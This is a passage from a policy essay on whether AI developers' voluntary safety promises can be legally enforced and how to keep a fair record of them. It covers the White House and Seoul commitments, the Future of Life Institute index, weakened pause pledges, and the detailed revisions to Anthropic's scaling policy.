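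The nonprofits may struggle to show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, and only public officials can collect civil penalties. If the nonprofits had standing and won, the court would be ordering a pause that most of the defendants never promised.

### What a company tells its investors

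A developer that sells shares to the public must describe its business in a registration statement, such as the one Anthropic filed in October 2026. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in that document without proving that the company knew it was wrong. For most other company announcements, investors must show intent or recklessness.

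The statement still has to be specific enough to be false. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California ruled against Hewlett-Packard shareholders who had sued after the chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code. The court held that such codes are aspirational and that the company had not claimed that everyone always obeyed its code. A developer that tells investors it is "committed to safety" could make much the same defence.

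Specific claims are legally riskier for a company than vague ones. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors about its safety record and cited accident rates before a 2010 explosion in its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Investors sued, a federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. An AI developer that reports passing a named test or having a named safeguard in place similarly gives investors a claim they can check against the facts.

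The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies extra protection from investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including promises. The protection applies if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statements were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic can't rely on the statute if it tells its first public investors that it plans to publish regular risk reports. Judges may still find that specific warnings kept such a prediction from misleading anyone. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, similar statements in its annual reports can qualify for the statute's protection.

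Candid warnings, such as those in Anthropic's filing, help the company in court. An investor who later sued Anthropic for failing to pause would have trouble identifying a misleading statement.

Investors sue under securities law to recover lost money, but a broken pause commitment may not cost them any. If a developer skips a promised pause, releases its model early and earns more, its shares could rise. Securities law would help the public only if the broken promise led to a disaster or scandal that lowered the share price, and by then it would be too late to pause.

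### Contracts and promises that people relied on

A public pledge can occasionally become a contract. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a reward of £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did so, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. The company had named an exact sum in the advertisement, specified what readers had to do to earn it, and stated that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity.

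A developer usually asks for nothing in return for a pledge, and without an exchange there is normally no contract. The pledge also seldom names anyone who could claim under it, and it usually says that the company may revise it.

American courts have a second doctrine, promissory estoppel, for people who relied on a promise without a contract. They must show that the promise was clear, that the speaker should have expected them to act on it, that they did act on it, and that enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy to what they lost. Two old industrial cases show how hard these claims are to win, even though the doctrine seems well suited to people who chose a job or a policy because of a safety framework.

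When U.S. Steel closed its plants in Youngstown, Ohio, workers sued because managers had said the plants would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers had made sacrifices to keep them profitable. In 1980 a federal appeals court ruled against the workers. It found that the company had made no sufficiently definite promise, and that the plants had not met the profitability condition anyway. An AI developer sued for breaking a conditional commitment to pause could likewise argue that the commitment was too indefinite or that its condition had not been met.

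The other case involved a local government in a similar position to the British ministers who held off from legislating. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan had given General Motors tax breaks for its Willow Run factory, and the company had talked of continued employment there, subject to favourable demand. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep the work at Willow Run. A state appeals court reversed the order in 1993, holding that a company's optimistic talk about jobs while seeking a tax break was not a promise. The ministers' case would probably be even weaker, because the township had at least given up tax revenue in a formal arrangement with the company.

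An employee may have a stronger claim if the company never intended to keep its promise. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), California's Supreme Court let an executive sue for fraud after an employer allegedly persuaded him to move from New York with false assurances of job security. He had to show that the employer did not intend to keep its promises when it made them, so the same claim would fail against a developer that meant its promise and later changed its mind.

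Negotiating a signed agreement reduces these difficulties. A testing institute can require access to a model by a fixed date, and a large customer can secure a right to cancel if the developer drops a named safeguard. A job candidate could ask to keep unvested shares if the company withdraws its pause commitment. Many developers would refuse, but the candidate would learn something about the promise from the refusal.

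### Power inside the company

A company's own structure can enforce a promise without a lawsuit. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. If the company broke an important promise, trustees with that power could elect new directors without having to prove a breach, and those directors could replace the chief executive.

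The trustees would not have to act, either. They serve the company's mission as they understand it, and they might agree with its leaders that a pause would do harm. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the founders' special shares may now give them a large say in any such vote. The Trust is therefore a check on leaders who have lost the trustees' confidence, but it gives outsiders no right to demand anything.

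Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its shareholders can sue if its directors fail to weigh its public purpose against profit. To sue, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. After a listing, even a small fund could own enough to sue. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A decision not to pause while rivals went ahead would very likely pass that test.

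Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities' assets, could attach conditions when the company restructured its business in October 2025. After investigating for a year and a half, the California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety.

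Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out more specific terms. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These terms are stronger than a safety framework because OpenAI made the commitments to officials who can act on them, and it can't drop them just by posting a new version. But the committee may choose not to use its power, and its members belong to OpenAI's own nonprofit. A promise to "prioritise safety" is also hard to enforce without an agreed measure of what it requires.

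Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, tried to enforce its original mission by suing over its move away from nonprofit control. He argued, among other things, that the company had broken the terms on which he gave money. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring before trial, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered to hear part of the case early. Unlike most people who rely on a developer's mission statement, Musk had given tens of millions of dollars and had years of correspondence with the other founders.

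### Whether enforcement makes developers promise less

Gallagher sees Anthropic's decision to write a separate document for the law as a warning. If the company with the strongest safety reputation minimises what it is bound to do, others will probably follow. British bidders similarly limited their obligations by choosing intention statements over undertakings. Executives may also become less frank about danger, now that the nonprofits have quoted executives' warnings in a lawsuit.

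Enforcement could affect how developers judge their own models' capabilities. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked dangerous capabilities, although he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A legal penalty for crossing a threshold without the promised safeguards would add to that pressure.

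The evidence that liability has already led developers to promise less is fairly weak. Anthropic put its legal obligations in a separate document, but that is one company's choice. If a $1 million penalty does little to deter developers, as Gallagher also argues, it is odd that Anthropic took such care to avoid it. Its lawyers may have feared a court's finding more than the fine, or they may have just been cautious. Liability also doesn't explain well why Anthropic ended its pause commitment in February 2026, because its legal obligations were already in the other document. The company itself blamed competition.

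A smaller promise can also be worth more if the developer is more likely to keep it. Suppose a developer would voluntarily promise a six-month pause, with a 10% chance of keeping its word, but would accept a binding obligation to pause for only one month, with a 90% chance of complying. The minister can expect an average of 0.6 months of pause from the first and 0.9 from the second. The voluntary promise would yield a longer expected pause if the chance of keeping it were above 15%, but the binding one would still be easier to plan around, since the developer would usually keep it.

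Williams and Freund prefer a company that admits its constraints to one that maintains promises it won't follow in practice. They also suggest commitments that would burden developers relatively little, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. Developers might accept legal liability for such promises without weakening them, because they could be confident of keeping them.

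For costlier safeguards, a legislature could set a minimum that developers' own rules must meet. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an expert body supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards, and companies don't choose the rules for their own audits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has suggested that SB 53's flexibility is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an arrangement that would partly meet this objection. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods.

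Legislators could also make it slower for developers to weaken their promises. SB 53 lets a developer explain a weaker framework up to 30 days after adopting it. If the law instead required six months' public notice before a weaker framework took effect, a minister would have some time to respond while the old promise still applied. Developers would then be warier of making ambitious promises, so a notice period would work best alongside a legal minimum.

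## Counting kept and broken promises

People who can't enforce a developer's promise often judge it by how the developer has treated past promises. But a record compiled from memory or the news will mostly contain promises that caused an argument, and will omit many that the developer kept without fuss and many that it quietly deleted.

### How to keep score

A fair record starts on the day the developer makes the promise. The record keeper should copy the exact words and save the page, because companies often take down old documents, as Wang and colleagues found when they scored the White House commitments. The entry should also give the promise's due date, or the condition that triggers it, and a rough estimate of what keeping it would cost.

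Anyone recording a promise should also write down in advance what would count as keeping it. Suppose a developer promises a safety report with every new model, then opens an experimental version to the public without one. Critics will say it broke its promise, and the developer will say it hasn't released the model yet. If the record already defines release as the day the public can first use the model, the dispute is easy to settle.

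Each promise then gets one of seven scores.

| Score | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it said on time | Anthropic's promise of September 2026 to admit outside evaluators |
| Late | It did so after the due date | Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Broken | The due date passed and it still hasn't done so | Mistral's promise to publish a safety framework |
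| Weakened | It changed the text to require less | Anthropic's pause commitment |
| Dropped | It withdrew the promise or stopped mentioning it | Google's pledge not to work on weapons |
| Not yet due | The date or condition hasn't arrived | OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, which runs to July 2027 |
| Unknown | Outsiders can't tell | Many companies' promises to secure model weights |

When a developer weakens a promise, the list should keep the original wording and add the new text as a separate entry. Otherwise the developer could get a perfect record by rewriting every promise just before it fell due.

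Suppose a developer has made 20 promises. It kept eight on time, was late with two, broke two, weakened two and dropped one. Three are not yet due, and the outcomes of two are unknown. Of the 17 that have come due, it kept between 8 (47%) and 10 (59%) on time, depending on how many of the two unknown ones it kept. Giving this range is more honest than giving a single figure, because it shows how much the result depends on outcomes that nobody outside the company can see.

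### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough count of this kind for AI. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, such as "internal red-teaming", and scored each of the 16 signers 1 or 0 on every indicator. A company earned a 1 only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Press reports and leaks did not count.

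The average company scored 52%, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed a year after the first group. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
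| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had published nothing, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security. Together, the 16 companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, and the researchers found no adequate published evidence for the other 40. If the published claims are true, the actual score could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

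Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to publish anything, so a missing document there is a failure. For the other seven, "unknown" would often be a fairer score than zero. Wang and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that the companies had made high-profile public commitments and said they supported transparency. The rule also lets each company raise its score by publishing more. But because the 52% figure counts only what companies could show, it probably understates what they did.

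Some of the scoring was generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, since they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety, only because they belonged to a government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

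The total also depends on how the researchers divided the promises. Public reporting supplied seven of the 30 indicators and securing model weights only three, so reporting counted for more than twice as much. If every commitment counts equally, the overall average falls to about 49%. A single score can also change an average. A table in one version of the paper gives Palantir full marks for securing model weights, which would raise the average for that commitment from 17% to 23%.

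Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 indicators and disagreed on 117, or about a quarter. Vague words such as "empower" caused many of the disagreements. The whole team then settled each one, refining the criteria as they went.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, some companies earned points for things they would have done anyway. A count of kept promises can't show how often making a promise changed what a company did.

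### Cheap promises raise the rate

All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they also do to sell the models, but only Google and Inflection earned the one for empowering trust and safety teams, which can cost money and delay products.

In July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, similarly told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. For instance, they had promised rewards for people who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered such rewards but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Stein-Perlman thought even this arguably complied, because the promise was so vague.

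His judgement of OpenAI shows how much the result can depend on what counts as keeping a promise. He said that OpenAI's reward scheme did not meet the commitment because it excluded all problems with models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks. OpenAI may have widened its scheme in the meantime, or the two assessments may have required different things.

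Suppose a developer keeps 17 of 18 promises that require little sacrifice, but neither of two that require a major one. It has kept 85% of its promises. That figure would badly mislead a minister relying on the developer to pause, because a pause would also require a major sacrifice. The record should therefore give separate rates for promises that require little sacrifice and those that require a major one, even if there are too few of the latter to support a precise estimate.

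### The Seoul pledge and a late report

Companies sometimes break even promises that take little more than staff time to keep. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The number of signers later rose to 20. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, only 12 of the 20 (60%) had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight without one included all three Chinese signers. The French developer Mistral still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

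Some of the companies that did publish are also hard to score. Elon Musk's company xAI produced only a draft in February 2025 and said it planned to revise it within three months. The finished version is dated 20 August. Whether xAI was late on its original promise depends on whether the draft counts.

The frameworks also contain few promises that anyone could score as kept or broken. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave them low marks. They found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises.

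The timing of Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a sharper dispute. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' capabilities, limits and safety tests. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. In early April Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. It published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them.

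Google's report was 22 days late if "release" means the first day the public could use the model, but early if it means general availability, which came in June. The first definition fits the purpose of the promise better, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Still, "late" is a fairer score than "broken", because Google did publish the report and the White House commitment set no deadline in days.

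### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to grade developers. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 indicators in six areas. They also surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

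| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades measure safety practices in general, of which keeping promises is only a small part, so a developer can get the highest grade even after weakening its most important promise. Anthropic got the highest grade of the nine developers for its safety framework, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat from that framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

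The reviewers' opinions also affect the grades. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". People with strong views can still grade fairly, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether less worried reviewers gave higher marks.

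Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It said that customers who download its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a reasonable objection to grades based on the safeguards a company runs itself, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, since Meta has also released model weights openly and did publish one.

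### Four pause pledges

The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. This is the index's most important finding for this subject, and it depends much less on the reviewers' opinions because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts of the companies' frameworks.

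| Developer | First pause pledge in its own framework | When it weakened the pledge | How long the original lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause whenever its ability to build bigger models outruns its safety procedures | February 2026: delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead | 29 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "Critical" after safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements in response to rivals | 16 months |
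| Google DeepMind | May 2024: hold back a model that reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready, or take other protective steps | February 2025: following its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. One reviewer judged the pledge effectively void by the April 2026 version | 9 to 23 months |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model whose "Critical" risk it cannot reduce | By June 2026, most likely in its new framework of 7 April | At most 16 months |

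The end dates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because the institute reported their retreats without dating them. Even on the longest estimates, none of the four pledges lasted 30 months in its original form. If a developer promises today to pause over a model it will build in three years, that pledge will have to last longer than any of these did.

A company that weakens a pledge before it falls due hasn't broken it. But if a government didn't require pauses by law because it was relying on the company's pledge to pause, it no longer has that pledge to rely on.

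The four retreats may also share a cause. According to one reviewer, all the developers' frameworks share the principle that a company need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors don't apply similar ones. If competition caused all four changes, they are better evidence of what will happen to the next pause pledge under similar competition, whoever makes it, than of each company's character.

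All four companies have also signed a joint version of this promise, the Seoul commitments, in which they agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. None of the four revisions changed that text. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can raise them and still comply. A record keeper should list the Seoul promise separately and note any change in the thresholds beside it.

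### Bans on military work

Several developers have also lifted restrictions on military use of their models. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. Meta's licence terms banned military use of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American agencies, their contractors and four allied countries. It later added more allies.

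Of the three, Google's change most clearly broke an expectation. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list of "applications we will not pursue", which included weapons. It removed the list in February 2025, saying that democracies should lead in AI and citing a complex geopolitical situation. By May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks.

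OpenAI's and Meta's bans were rules for customers, and a company that sets such a rule doesn't necessarily promise to keep it in place. Google said what it would not do itself, which is much closer to a commitment. A careful record would mark Google's pledge as dropped and list the other two as policy changes, noting that employees or customers may have taken the bans for promises.

The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic also reversed an earlier ban, but the Institute's detailed record of Anthropic's military work lists no such ban. The record lists defence deals from November 2024 onwards, and then a limit that Anthropic kept. In February 2026 the company refused a Pentagon demand for "any lawful use" of its models, because it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to military supply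 chains, a label never before applied to an American company.

This is one of the few expensive commitments that a developer has demonstrably stood by, at least in negotiation. It is harder to tell whether military users respect the limits. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use had stayed within the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

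### Climate targets that disappeared

AI developers have made too few expensive promises with deadlines for a reliable estimate of how often they keep them, so it helps to look at comparable promises from elsewhere. Corporate climate targets are a good candidate because companies set them voluntarily and publicly, years ahead, and usually face no legal penalty for missing them.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions reduction targets were due in 2020. It included only targets that had run for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought.

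| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair is an example of the case in the last row. In 2017 the airline said that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by 17% from the 2013 level. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target but contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

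Of the 721 companies that reported a result, 633, or 88%, had kept their word. Counting every disappeared target as a failure lowers the rate to 61%. The true rate is probably in between. Jiang and colleagues used companies' published emissions to work out the results for some of the disappeared targets, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 disappeared targets, about 118 would have been met, and the overall rate would be 72%.

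Some companies had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, so a target's disappearance isn't always an attempt to hide failure. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020. Disappearances were more common in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may face more pressure to succeed, which makes quietly removing a target more attractive than missing it. Laws such as SB 53, which let developers rewrite the frameworks they must follow, could have a similar effect.

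Climate targets are an imperfect comparison for AI promises. They name a quantity and a year, so they are much easier to score than most AI promises. Companies could also work towards them gradually, while pausing may require a developer to give up a great deal at once. Companies in high-emission industries, where cuts tend to be harder, met their targets less often. The success rate for climate targets is therefore a better guide to dated promises that a developer can work towards, such as improving its security by a certain year, than to pause commitments.

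### Who keeps the record

Companies tend to announce their successes. Twelve of the firms in the climate study issued press releases about their results, and all 12 had met their targets. Journalists also reported mostly on successes, covering 48 of the firms that met their targets, three of those that missed them, and none of those whose targets had disappeared.

Many of the most careful observers of AI developers are critics, who tend to record broken promises more often than kept ones. A late safety report may prompt a letter from members of parliament, but campaign groups have little reason to write about one published on time. Suppose a developer has kept 30 promises and broken 10. If its critics record 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, their list will contain eight broken promises and six kept ones. The developer will seem to have kept 43% of its promises, when it actually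 kept 75%.

Combining the company's list with the critics' list helps, but the result will still omit promises that neither side thought worth mentioning. It is better to list promises when developers make them, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and later check whether each one was kept. A legislature's research staff could do this for the leading developers at little cost.

Record keepers can also unintentionally discourage companies from admitting broken promises. All three companies whose missed climate targets reached the press had admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did worse than expected in the days after the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little about the cause, but across all the companies that missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found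 no significant penalty from investors, the media or most environmental ratings. A company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to mention a missed target than to admit it. To avoid rewarding silence, a record keeper should treat a promise that disappears without explanation at least as severely as a failure that the company admits.

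## When a promise is revised before it falls due: Anthropic's pause commitment

A careful record would list Anthropic's pause commitment as weakened, because the company rewrote it in February 2026 before any model had triggered it. Readers can't tell from that label how much blame the company deserves or how far to rely on its next promise, because a revision can be an honest correction of a rule that no longer makes sense or a way to escape a promise at the last moment without technically breaking it.

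### What each version required

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause if it could build a model but couldn't yet put in place the safeguards for that model's level. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need, so at those levels it was promising to wait for safeguards that nobody had yet described.

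The 2023 text had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. Anthropic would consult governments first and argue its case publicly as far as it could.

Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote added a much broader escape clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes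 the "most notable changes" of October 2024 at length, but doesn't mention the broader escape clause.

Anthropic loosened smaller requirements too. In October 2024 it admitted that, during the policy's first year, it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests could not show whether a model was still a safe distance below a danger threshold. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, because hurried tests were worse, and replaced a numerical safety margin with a general requirement.

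In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking weapons would more likely get around its filters than steal the weights. That may well be right, but anyone relying on the earlier wording had eight days to notice the change before the standard took effect.

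The pause commitment remained in every version up to 2.2, as Williams and Freund describe. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced it with promises to delay in two situations. The table shows what Anthropic would do under each text if it had a dangerous model and its safeguards weren't ready.

| Situation | September 2023 | October 2024 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone | Pause | Pause | Delay, until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
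| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay, until it matches them |
| A close rival is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards, while admitting the danger | No commitment to pause |
| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause | Pause | Anthropic uses its judgement |

Until 2026, Anthropic's commitment required it to pause unless an exception applied. Now it requires a delay only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic expects to lack that evidence in many cases. The last row of the table may therefore apply more often than the first two.

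The new promises also cover fewer models. They apply only to "highly capable" ones, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The old commitment also covered a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make weapons.

### The later revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. This commits Anthropic to considering a pause, and the company described the change as a clarification.

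In May Anthropic redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording lowers the required damage to about that of COVID-19 but requires more skill from the model, which must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

The July revision has more bearing on pausing, because it changed the definition of "highly capable". A model can meet that definition if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In the example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), more chips and better methods together normally multiply the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, so doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81, which is two years' progress in one.

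The July wording adds a second baseline for judging whether the pace of progress has doubled. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9, which was also the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the pace that people would otherwise have expected. That could have been enough under the April wording. Under the July wording, Anthropic must also see double the fastest earlier pace, which would be a factor of 81 (9 × 9). The trend must also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

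Anthropic's reason is sensible as far as it goes. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace isn't a sign of that. But the change also means a model has to do more before any commitment to delay applies. Anthropic still listed this version as the current one on 2 December 2026.

### What Anthropic kept and what it added

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 remain in place. They include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers), tighter access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve these protections whatever its rivals do. The old policy deserves some credit for pushing the company to build them.

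Much of what the old policy would have required at higher levels now appears as recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic thinks any developer with a model that automates research should be able to argue strongly that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will campaign for such standards, but it doesn't promise to meet them alone.

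For its own work, the company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. These are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It gave itself until January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated attacker with the outsiders' results from April to September.

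A goal like this is easier to track than the pause commitment was. It has a date, a method of assessment and an honest estimate of the odds of meeting it, and Anthropic keeps the original wording online after removing the goal from the roadmap. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, and missing it would not have required the company to stop anything.

The other main addition is regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it is going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must say so and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Version 2.0 required a similar admission in exchange for lowering safeguards, so Anthropic has kept its duty to explain itself even though it has removed most of its duty to stop.

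### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said that its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests don't establish that they are dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available before such trials finish.

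This uncertainty undermined one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. A company that isn't sure whether its model is dangerous would struggle to persuade others that an international response is needed. Meanwhile, policymakers had shifted their attention towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about AI safety. Anthropic also feared it could not build the safeguards for the highest levels without help from governments and other developers.

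Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. It considered this and decided that it would defeat the purpose of the policy. That decision counts in its favour, because outsiders would have been less likely to notice a loose standard than a deleted promise.

Anthropic's main argument, however, is that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also depends on rivals carrying on at much the same speed without Anthropic. Amodei (2026) casts some doubt on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company speeds up its rivals by racing, they should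 slow down at least a little when it stops. Pausing alone may still be a mistake, but it would do more good than the policy implies.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself and not for the company. He is not a neutral witness, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he was criticising an approach he had helped to devise, which makes his criticism more interesting than a newcomer's would be.

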